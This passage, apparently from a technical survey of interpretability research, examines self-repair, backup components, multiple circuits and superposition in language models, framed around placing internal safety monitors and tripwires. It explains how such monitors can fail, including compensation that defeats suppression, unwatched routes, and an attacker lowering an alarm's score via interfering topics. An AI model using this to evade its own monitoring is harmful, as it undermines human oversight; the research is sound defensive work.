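D is the direct contribution that the damage removes. R is how much less the suppressing heads (those, like 10.7, that lower the favoured name's logit) subtract after the damage, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. Ablating the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, led to a repair of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation.

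Self-repair varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models using ablations that removed 0.5 logits from each. The 410-million-weight model made up the whole loss, while in the 12-billion-weight model about 0.38 of the 0.5 still reached the output. Part of the reason is that the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release. Its backup heads still make up part of the loss. In a related test that removed 0.85 logits from the large model, the loss at the output was 0.58. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers held the main backup heads at their original outputs, and to 1.02 when they held the suppressing heads as well. The backup response was also more spread out in the large model, where it took 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response, compared with one head in the 1-billion-weight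 model.

Why training produces backups at all is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine a running guess at the next token. A head that could move a name would then do so only if no earlier head had. In support, they found that the backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they also note that heads with more basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against a general rule.

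### A dose instead of a deletion

Anti-erasure and a true backup work differently in the intact model but can look the same under ablation. In anti-erasure, a later component is already opposing the signal and stops when the signal is removed. In a true backup, a component that did little before the ablation compensates for the loss. A single ablation cannot distinguish them because it gives only two measurements, one with the signal and one without.

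In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal by degrees. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. The margin is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one.

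Ahmad and colleagues first looked for the source of the signal among "directions", mostly single neurons, each of which writes along a fixed vector that promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "fake". In each model, one or two neurons stood out. Giving this "core" the activations it has on the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over the two statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%. This swap replaces the signal with its opposite, so swapping every activation in the network would make the model answer for the partner statement and reverse the sign of the summed margin, a fall of 200%. On that scale the core accounts for a little over a quarter of the effect, so the paper's conclusion that it carries more than half is generous. All four models still gave the right verdicts on average after the core was swapped.

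The dose axis puts every possible setting of a core neuron on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

so λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, λ = 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it favours neither verdict, and λ = −1 gives it the partner's value. Conversely, forcing the activation to any value v amounts to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

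Suppose the activation is 3 on the prompt and −1 on the partner. The midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of λ = 2 × 1/(−4) = −0.5. This overshoots neutral and pushes the model halfway towards the opposite verdict. If the partner's activation is 2 instead, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. Ordinary ablations therefore apply a different and uncontrolled dose to each prompt, which would help explain why measurements of self-repair are so noisy. Replacing activations with their average has the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, it put the dose for name mover 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs.

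With the core held at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of each later direction. They gave the direction the activation it has on the partner prompt, with the core dosed correspondingly there, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict and a negative E that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they found that

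E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, fitted separately for true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction is coupled to the core. They call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight. The table shows one counterweight, a neuron in Qwen, on true statements, with fitted values own = −1.78 and γ = −1.16.

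| Dose λ | Contribution according to the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 (partner's value) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| −7 | 6.35 | 4.08 |

In the intact model, this neuron strongly opposes the right verdict. As the core's signal weakens and reverses, the neuron opposes the verdict less, and it supports the verdict only at doses that the core never receives in ordinary use. The neuron acts as a counterweight that responds even to small reductions in the signal. This is what Ahmad and colleagues mean when they say that the compensation exists before any ablation. In an ablation study, the neuron might look like a backup that switched on, but such a backup would stay at its usual level until the signal had fallen far enough and then rise.

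Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. This test checked only whether the slope was zero, not whether the response was straight, although the 68 are usually described as following the law. In a separate test of the response's shape, lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them even better, so the true response is slightly curved. The evidence supports a smooth, roughly proportional response and counts against a switch, but it does not establish an exact law.

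The network's weights offer some independent support. In every model, directions that read more strongly along the vector that the core writes tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment correlated about equally well with the directions' effects in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

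A component with a negative slope can also support the answer in the intact model. With own = 1 and γ = −0.4, a direction contributes 0.6 normally, 1 when the core is neutral and 1.4 when the core is reversed. It supports the answer in all three cases, and "opposition" refers only to the part of its contribution that depends on the core. Many components that people would call backups behave this way. The two accounts disagree about whether the response is gradual, so the sign of the slope can't show which is right.

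### The name movers again

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the circuit in GPT-2 Small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them. Seven of the ten had a significant slope and a nearly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was the negative name mover 10.7, with a slope of −0.886, and the next strongest had a slope of −0.127.

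The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved at first but became nearly straight when the researchers also held 10.7 at its partner value. This suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

The two remaining exceptions are harder to reconcile with the theory. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, yet Wang and colleagues had listed them among the four backups that most resemble name movers. Of the other two, 10.10 had a slope of only −0.018, and 9.0 is in the same layer as the core, so the intervention cannot affect it. The method thus explains the release of suppression well, but explains much less about the heads for which backup behaviour was named. One reason may be that Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, whereas the original experiment removed all three. The number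 of heads with significant slopes also depends on how the reference activations are computed, since all ten had significant slopes when the researchers used a different method.

Gupta and colleagues found that their backup heads contributed more after a full ablation of the retrieval heads, but barely changed when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backups' input. The backups must therefore be responding partly to changes elsewhere in the network. A fixed coupling could still describe the overall result, but it would run through several components and be harder to read from the weights.

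The scope of the dose law is also narrow. The main experiments asked one binary question, read the answer at a single token, and used directions that were easy to recognise from their vocabulary. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for long answers or decisions to refuse.

### Choosing where to put a monitor

An engineer who used ablation to measure the contribution of the three name movers in GPT-2 Small would credit them with only 5% to 11% of the margin, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Measuring direct effects avoids this error but introduces another, because it counts contributions that later components routinely cancel.

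Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does only limited damage to importance rankings based on ablation. Importance is so unevenly spread that a component can lose a good part of its measured effect to self-repair and still stand out, so the errors should mainly affect borderline components. That is reassuring for roughly mapping a circuit, but less so for building a monitor that must cover every component that could produce an unsafe answer.

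Backups are harder to find than the components they replace. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, because the two can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one alone has no effect. The remedy is to remove the known components first, then ablate each remaining candidate and look for those whose effect has grown. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

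The search depends on removing the right components. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. An engineer who has found one mechanism for an unsafe behaviour can therefore look for its backups, but cannot start the search from a mechanism that nobody has found. The method was also much less precise elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the repair it actually carried was only 0.12, although the two agreed in eleven of the tests.

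### Reading a component and suppressing it

A monitor that only reads an activation leaves λ at 1 on the dose axis, so backups have no loss to respond to and counterweights do not relax. Self-repair is therefore no reason to doubt an alarm that has worked on the intact model. Counterweights may even be useful to monitor. A direction can have a nonzero E only if its activation differs between the two prompts, so a counterweight carries some information about the verdict even though it opposes that verdict.

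A tripwire that responds by suppressing the component can fail, however, because later components may compensate. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request whenever the logit for complying exceeds the logit for refusing, and the current margin is 1.5. The watched component contributes 2 of this, so an engineer expects that zeroing it will bring the margin down to −0.5 and produce a refusal. If later components restore 70% of the loss, as in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the margin falls by only 0.6, to 0.9, and the model still complies even though the alarm was correct.

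This conclusion is an inference, because the experiments on self-repair used names, facts and ordinary text, and none of them tested a tripwire. In the nearest case involving a safety behaviour, Liu and colleagues tried to weaken refusal in Gemma-2-9B by ablating neurons and failed. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues sharply reduced the success of attacks by forcing neurons to their "harmful" level. Counterweights could in principle resist that kind of intervention too, but any resistance was evidently too weak to defeat it in that experiment.

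The amount of self-repair will also differ between models. In the Pythia experiments, the largest model restored only about a quarter of what it lost, which would make suppression more effective in it than in the smallest. This trend comes from one task, so it isn't a reliable guide to other behaviours. An engineer can test suppression directly by suppressing the component on unsafe requests and checking whether the model still complies. Stopping the answer or sending it for review avoids the problem, because neither depends on how the rest of the network responds.

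## Several internal routes to the same behaviour

Self-repair is a problem for safeguards that intervene in the network. A monitor that only reads activations can fail in a simpler way, because the model may produce the unsafe behaviour without using the watched component. A narrow monitor is therefore enough only if every route to the behaviour passes through a watched component and leaves a trace there that the monitor can read.

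### Gates and cuts

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when component A retrieves the relevant facts and component B starts an answer instead of a refusal. A and B form an AND gate, so a monitor on either one could catch every dangerous answer, although the monitor on B would also raise false alarms on harmless answers such as cake recipes. Now suppose a third component, C, can also retrieve the facts. A and C form an OR gate, so a monitor on A misses every dangerous answer for which C supplies the facts instead of A.

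The model's graph has two paths from request to answer, one through A and B and the other through C and B. A cut is a set of components that every path crosses. B is a cut by itself, and so are A and C together, but A alone is not. The monitor that covers every path with the fewest components reads the smallest cut whose members carry a usable signal.

The strength of a real component's output varies with the prompt, so the same two heads can act as an OR gate on some prompts and an AND gate on others. In the earlier toy model, two heads that each wrote 1.2 towards a threshold of 1 formed an OR gate. If they each wrote 0.6, they would form an AND gate. A head that looks indispensable on the test prompts may therefore be dispensable on prompts where the other head writes more strongly.

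In GPT-2 Small, cuts can be hard to find by testing one part at a time. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the name-completion task and removed connections between components instead of whole components. Removing any one of three particular connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two of them reduced it to about 31%. Each pair thus behaves like a cut, although no single connection does. Guessing would give 50%, so the remaining network must have favoured the wrong name, and this isn't a pure case of a blocked route.

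### What an unwatched route costs

If each unsafe case uses one route, the total miss rate is

total miss rate = Σ (share of unsafe cases on route r) × (miss rate on route r).

Suppose three routes carry 90%, 9% and 1% of the unsafe cases. A monitor on the first route misses 1% of the cases there and all of the cases on the other two. Its overall miss rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 100% + 0.01 × 100% = 10.9%. Even a perfect monitor on the first route would miss 10%. Adding a monitor with a 1% miss rate on the second route lowers the overall miss rate to 1.99%, and about half of the remaining misses come from the unmonitored third route.

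| Shares of the three routes | Miss rate, first route watched | Miss rate, first two routes watched |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 10.9% | 1.99% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 90.1% | 80.2% |

The second monitor can increase false alarms. If each monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of safe cases, the pair raises one on between 2% and 4%, depending on how often their false alarms coincide. Some unsafe cases may also involve two routes at once, so either of two monitors could catch them. The formula can account for these cases if the engineer counts them as a separate category.

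The shares can move from the first row of the table to the last without any change to the weights if people start sending requests in a new format or an attacker finds a prompt that uses the third route. A low miss rate on current requests is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate on future ones, unless the monitors cover a cut.

### Many circuits for one task

Establishing whether a real model has several routes is difficult, and most of the evidence comes from automated searches for circuits. Such a search keeps a small fraction of the connections between components, disables the rest and checks whether the model can still do a given task. Researchers have usually presented the resulting circuit as the mechanism for that task.

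Chen and colleagues tested this assumption by searching repeatedly and penalising each new search for reusing connections that earlier searches had selected. On the name task they obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 connections. Each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in either. Pairs of circuits for eight other standard tasks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. After 20 searches on the name task, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

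Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce. The paper describes it as close to chance.

A theorem in the same paper explains why circuits with little overlap might be common. Its proof treats the network as approximately linear near its normal operation, so that each connection the circuit keeps adds a fixed vector to the logits. A circuit's output is then a sum of such vectors. Let E be the number of available connections, s the number a circuit keeps, B the most that one connection can add to any logit, and D the number of logits under consideration across all prompts. Dividing the possible outputs into boxes with sides of length δ gives at most

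K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. There are (E choose s) possible circuits. If they outnumber the boxes by a large enough factor,

(E choose s) / K > 1 + V,

then some box must contain two circuits with little overlap. V is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap heavily with any given one. The two circuits in the box differ by at most δ in every logit. The last step concerns the answer itself. If the full model's preferred token leads by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the circuit chooses the same token.

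The argument is weaker than the experiments. Two circuits that share a box agree with each other, but both could be wrong. Their agreement with the full model is an additional assumption. The linear approximation is doubtful for circuits that discard 96% of the connections, and the proof leaves out normalisation, which contributes to self-repair. The counting condition can also fail. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and so at most 2^156 circuits. With two logits on each of 100 prompts, the bound on the number of boxes is at least 2^200, so the argument does not guarantee that any two circuits share a box. The finer graph used in the experiments has more connections and so allows more circuits. The theorem makes it unsurprising that large networks contain many circuits for one task, but it does not prove that a particular network does.

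The experiments also don't establish that the intact model uses each circuit, only that each works when everything else is disabled. Removing the first of the two circuits from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy drops to 46%. An independent second route would have kept the model working. The search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, so each one contains something like a cut (a set of connections whose removal blocks every path) as well as a complete path. In a simple graph, a complete path must cross every cut, so any two such circuits would have to share something. The 20 circuits did share 11 connections, which were enough for more than 90% accuracy.

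The three connections described earlier come from this shared part, and their wiring suggests that isolating a circuit can create a new mechanism. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On their own, they produce the right name in 86.7% of cases. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. With nothing reaching the inputs that direct its attention, it would attend equally to all the words so far. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score for "John" more, leaving "Mary" as the answer. If this explanation is right, the isolated circuit's answer depends on how often each name occurs, while the intact model relies mainly on its name movers.

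An engineer would also have to monitor fewer places than the low overlap between connections suggests. A monitor on a head reads the head's output, whichever later component uses it, and Chen and colleagues found that their circuits shared far more components than connections.

### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reason to doubt that different circuits mean different mechanisms in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and found 75 circuits.

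Most of the structural difference between circuits came from repeating the search. In the largest model, circuits for different bands overlapped by 37% on average, which made them look specialised, but circuits for the same band, found with fresh samples of words, overlapped by only 39%.

The functional tests showed almost no specialisation. Connections that the search selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also took the residual stream from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the same four models, the answer followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

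To check that these tests don't always find a single mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect separate routes, at least when they differ this much.

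The negative result covers only copying, a task with one well-known mechanism, and only changes in word frequency. The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. So a route that handled 1% of cases could go undetected, and in the example above such a route caused half of the remaining misses.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two methods on six tasks and five models. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, whereas circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Finding two different lists of important heads therefore doesn't prove that a model has two routes to the same behaviour.

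Their results also make it hard to choose how finely to divide the network. At the level of whole heads and MLPs, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. But with the same method, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task only 0.7 percentage points less than ablating its own. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but the recurring neurons made up a median of 3.9% of an example's circuit. Some of this variation is probably noise, since rankings of single neurons are unreliable. Even so, a short list of neurons chosen from average scores may include few of the neurons that matter in a particular case.

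### When variants of a task need different circuits

The case for distinct mechanisms is stronger when the prompts differ in what the model has to do. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the subject matter or the complexity, for example by naming three people instead of two. They then tested in three models whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections. They measured the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovered, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

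| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

This result does not show that all 93 pairs have separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the shortfall exceeded the noise in their measurements, so some failures may be small. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. In the copying experiments, circuits for rare words transferred better to common words than circuits for common words did to rare ones, apparently because the rare-word circuits were larger. Circuit size was fixed for the 93 pairs, so it cannot be the whole explanation there, but the circuit for a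 harder variant may still include parts that an easier variant can do without. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

Even when a model uses different components for different inputs, they may not form separate routes. In one Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list recovered 93% of the full model's performance on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. For the objects in between, performance and circuit overlap declined with distance along the list. When a model shifts gradually from one set of components to another, there is no natural boundary between routes, so any estimate of the share of cases each route handles would be partly arbitrary.

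A successful circuit can contain two separate mechanisms while appearing to be one, which is more troubling for a monitor's designers. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of addition and box questions. It recovered 92% of the full model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than having no circuit, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was mostly a union of these two, with only 2% of its connections belonging to neither. An engineer who searched a mixed collection of unsafe requests could likewise find one convincing circuit, monitor its strongest components, and cover only the most common kind of request. Testing the monitor separately on each kind would expose the problem, but only if the engineer had identified the relevant kinds.

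Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined uniqueness at the level of single neurons in three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Each question needed two steps. For example, answering who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* requires identifying Simba, then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the main character. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the right one, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

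A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. Where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on its own for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this difference is only suggestive.

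These subsets need not be separate routes. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and when effects add, a group that can move the margin by at least twice the required amount can often be split into two halves that are each sufficient. That would also explain why alternatives were more common when the lead was small. The experiment shows that intervening on different sets of neurons can change the same answer, but it doesn't show that the model produces the answer by different means on different occasions, which would defeat a monitor.

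### Removing a circuit and searching again

If a model has a second complete route, researchers should be able to find it by removing the first and then searching. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this in GPT-2 Small and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They studied the models' preference for a person or a thing as the next word. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", whereas "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm".

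The researchers took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. It contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. Disabling only the 20 highest-ranked connections, a small part of each circuit, left at most 6% of the effect in any model. Disabling any other set of 20 they tried, including 100 random samples from the connections ranked 21 to 200, left at least 58%.

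They then removed the whole circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.05% of the effect. When they removed only the top 20 connections, which left almost all of the network available, the best circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. This is good evidence against a strong, compact backup for this behaviour. In the name task, by contrast, backup heads restored most of the performance.

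Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might be spread over many connections or appear only with a different search objective. The core's location suggests another limit, because one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which helps prepare the verb for later layers. Removing a connection so near the input can disable every later route at once. The result would then show that the routes share a starting point, and a monitor there would detect which verb the sentence contains before the model has computed a continuation.

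The circuits also failed to cover related tasks. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the expected answers, from common nouns to names, the original circuits were right in only 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. A search that finds no backup for one set of prompts therefore can't rule out another route for a different set. For a safety behaviour, an engineer would have to repeat the search for each kind of unsafe request and add a monitor for any second route it found.

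### The residual stream as a cut

One cut exists in every transformer and needs no search. Let H(ℓ) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at all token positions. The later layers have no other source of information about the prompt, so the probabilities for the next token are

P = F(H(ℓ)),

where F is the rest of the network. If two prompts gave exactly the same H(ℓ), the model would have to treat them identically from there on. When a model is about to comply with one request and refuse another, their streams must already differ somewhere at layer ℓ, whichever heads and neurons produced the difference.

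Monitoring a few heads gives no such guarantee. Other heads and MLPs write to the same residual stream, and anything that earlier layers wrote stays in it. Even monitoring every head and neuron in one layer would not cover every path, because information can pass that layer in the stream, unchanged by the layer's components.

The guarantee also depends on reading all token positions. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the stream at only the last position with the stream from a prompt that had a different answer. When they did this in the first few layers, the model never gave the other prompt's answer. When they did it at the most effective later layer, the four larger models gave that answer in 92% to 98% of cases. In the early layers, the information about the answer was still at an earlier position because attention had not yet moved it. A monitor that reads only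 the newest token can miss information for the same reason. During a long answer, the monitor would also have to read each new position as the model produces it, since every token involves another pass through the network.

Information can pass through the cut without being readable to a given probe. The input is a cut, since all the model's information about a request enters there, but the words of a dangerous request do not show whether the model will comply, which later layers have to compute. Punzo and colleagues found a similar delay in a much simpler task. The two kinds of verb were already clearly separated in the stream before the first layer, but the strongest direct contributions to the choice between a person and a thing came mostly from later MLPs.

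A component can even be important to the answer while carrying almost no information about it. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons of a small Qwen model to zero, which reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. A monitor therefore could not have used them to tell one answer from another.

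A probe on the full stream may also detect only one of the routes that pass through it. Suppose one route to an unsafe answer adds (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 1). A probe fitted only to examples of the first route might have weights (1, 0), so it would score the first route 1 and the second 0. Weights of (1, 1) would catch both, but researchers would need examples of the second route to know that the second entry mattered. Researchers who read the whole stream do not have to find every component that might be involved, but their training examples still have to include the different ways the behaviour can arise.

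## Concepts spread over many neurons

The residual stream carries all the information about a request that the later layers receive, but a monitor still has to pick out the sign of danger. The difficulty depends on how the network represents its concepts. A threshold on a single neuron is enough if that neuron is dedicated to the concept. But if the concept is a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns, a monitor on one of them will confuse the concept with others.

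### Three concepts on two neurons

In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over several neurons, so it has a direction with one number per neuron. For example, a hypothetical layer of two neurons has to represent three topics. Text about baking produces the activations (1, 0), text about football (0, 1) and text about weapons (0.8, 0.8).

The first neuron's activation is 0.8 for weapons and 1 for baking, so an alarm that monitors only this neuron can't catch weapons without also going off for baking. An alarm on only the second neuron would have the same problem with football. But the two activations sum to 1.6 for weapons and 1 for either of the other topics, so a threshold of 1.3 on the sum separates weapons from both.

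This layer is an example of superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. In general, if concept j has direction d(j) and is present with strength x(j), the activations are h = Σ x(j) d(j), and a probe looking for concept i reads

w·h = x(i) [w·d(i)] + Σ x(j) [w·d(j)], with the sum over every other concept j.

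The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. A monitor on one neuron can't reduce the interference that neuron receives, because its weights on all other neurons are zero. A probe on many neurons can have weights that make w·d(j) small for many other concepts at once.

Weights can't remove all interference. A text about both baking and football gives (1, 1), which sets off the weapons alarm. No other weights would help, because (1, 1) is a stronger version of the weapons pattern. Superposition therefore works well only when overlapping concepts rarely appear together. Interference can also be negative, so an attacker who found a topic with the right overlap could lower the alarm's score by adding that topic to a request.

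Spreading a concept over several neurons doesn't cause interference by itself. For example, two concepts represented along (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two neurons, but their directions are at right angles, so each can be recovered correctly with a weighted sum even when both are present.

### The case for reading neurons directly

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and argued that polysemanticity makes individual neurons a poor unit for understanding a network. Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemanticity, and much of the field switched from studying neurons to studying learned substitutes. Several 2026 studies argue that this switch was premature, although they measured different things.

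Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured control. Their task for Llama 3.1 8B was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by a gradient estimate of their effect on the margin between the singular and the plural verb. Then they kept the top k, set all the others to their average activations, and computed

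faithfulness = (margin with only these k neurons intact − baseline) / (full margin − baseline),

where the baseline is the margin with every neuron averaged. A second score, completeness, uses the margin when only the k neurons are averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the verb, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. The completeness score matters most for monitoring, because it means the remaining neurons could not make up for the loss of these 200. However, the attention heads keep running even in the baseline, so the scores cover only the part of the behaviour that depends on neurons. The sentences also followed four simple templates.

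In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examines whether each neuron has a describable job. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be a single concept that had broadened during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

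Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold has to make the same choice. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering its threshold to catch more mentions of the ship would also trigger alarms for steam engines.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model predicted with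 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than the near misses that cause errors in a safety monitor.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, counting the neurons each needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. These neurons are needed to predict text in general, not for any one concept, so the counts don't show how many neurons a safety monitor should cover. But they are evidence against the hope that larger models will rely on fewer neurons.

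Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still fire in unrelated contexts, however. In the paper's example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. Although the neuron's output is clear, a monitor that used it to detect hacking questions would also flag questions about the Bible.

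### One job, several neurons

If nearly every neuron represented only one concept, a monitor on a single neuron would give few confusing alarms. It could still miss most of what it was meant to detect, because other neurons may represent the same concept or a closely related one.

Arora and colleagues found a small example of this when they traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 whose descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups. One group of four prepares the model to name a capital city. Scaling the strongest of the four up or down changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. So a single neuron can have a lot of control over an answer even though three others share its role. Scaling all six neurons in another group, which represents the idea of a state,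 did not change the model's top answer.

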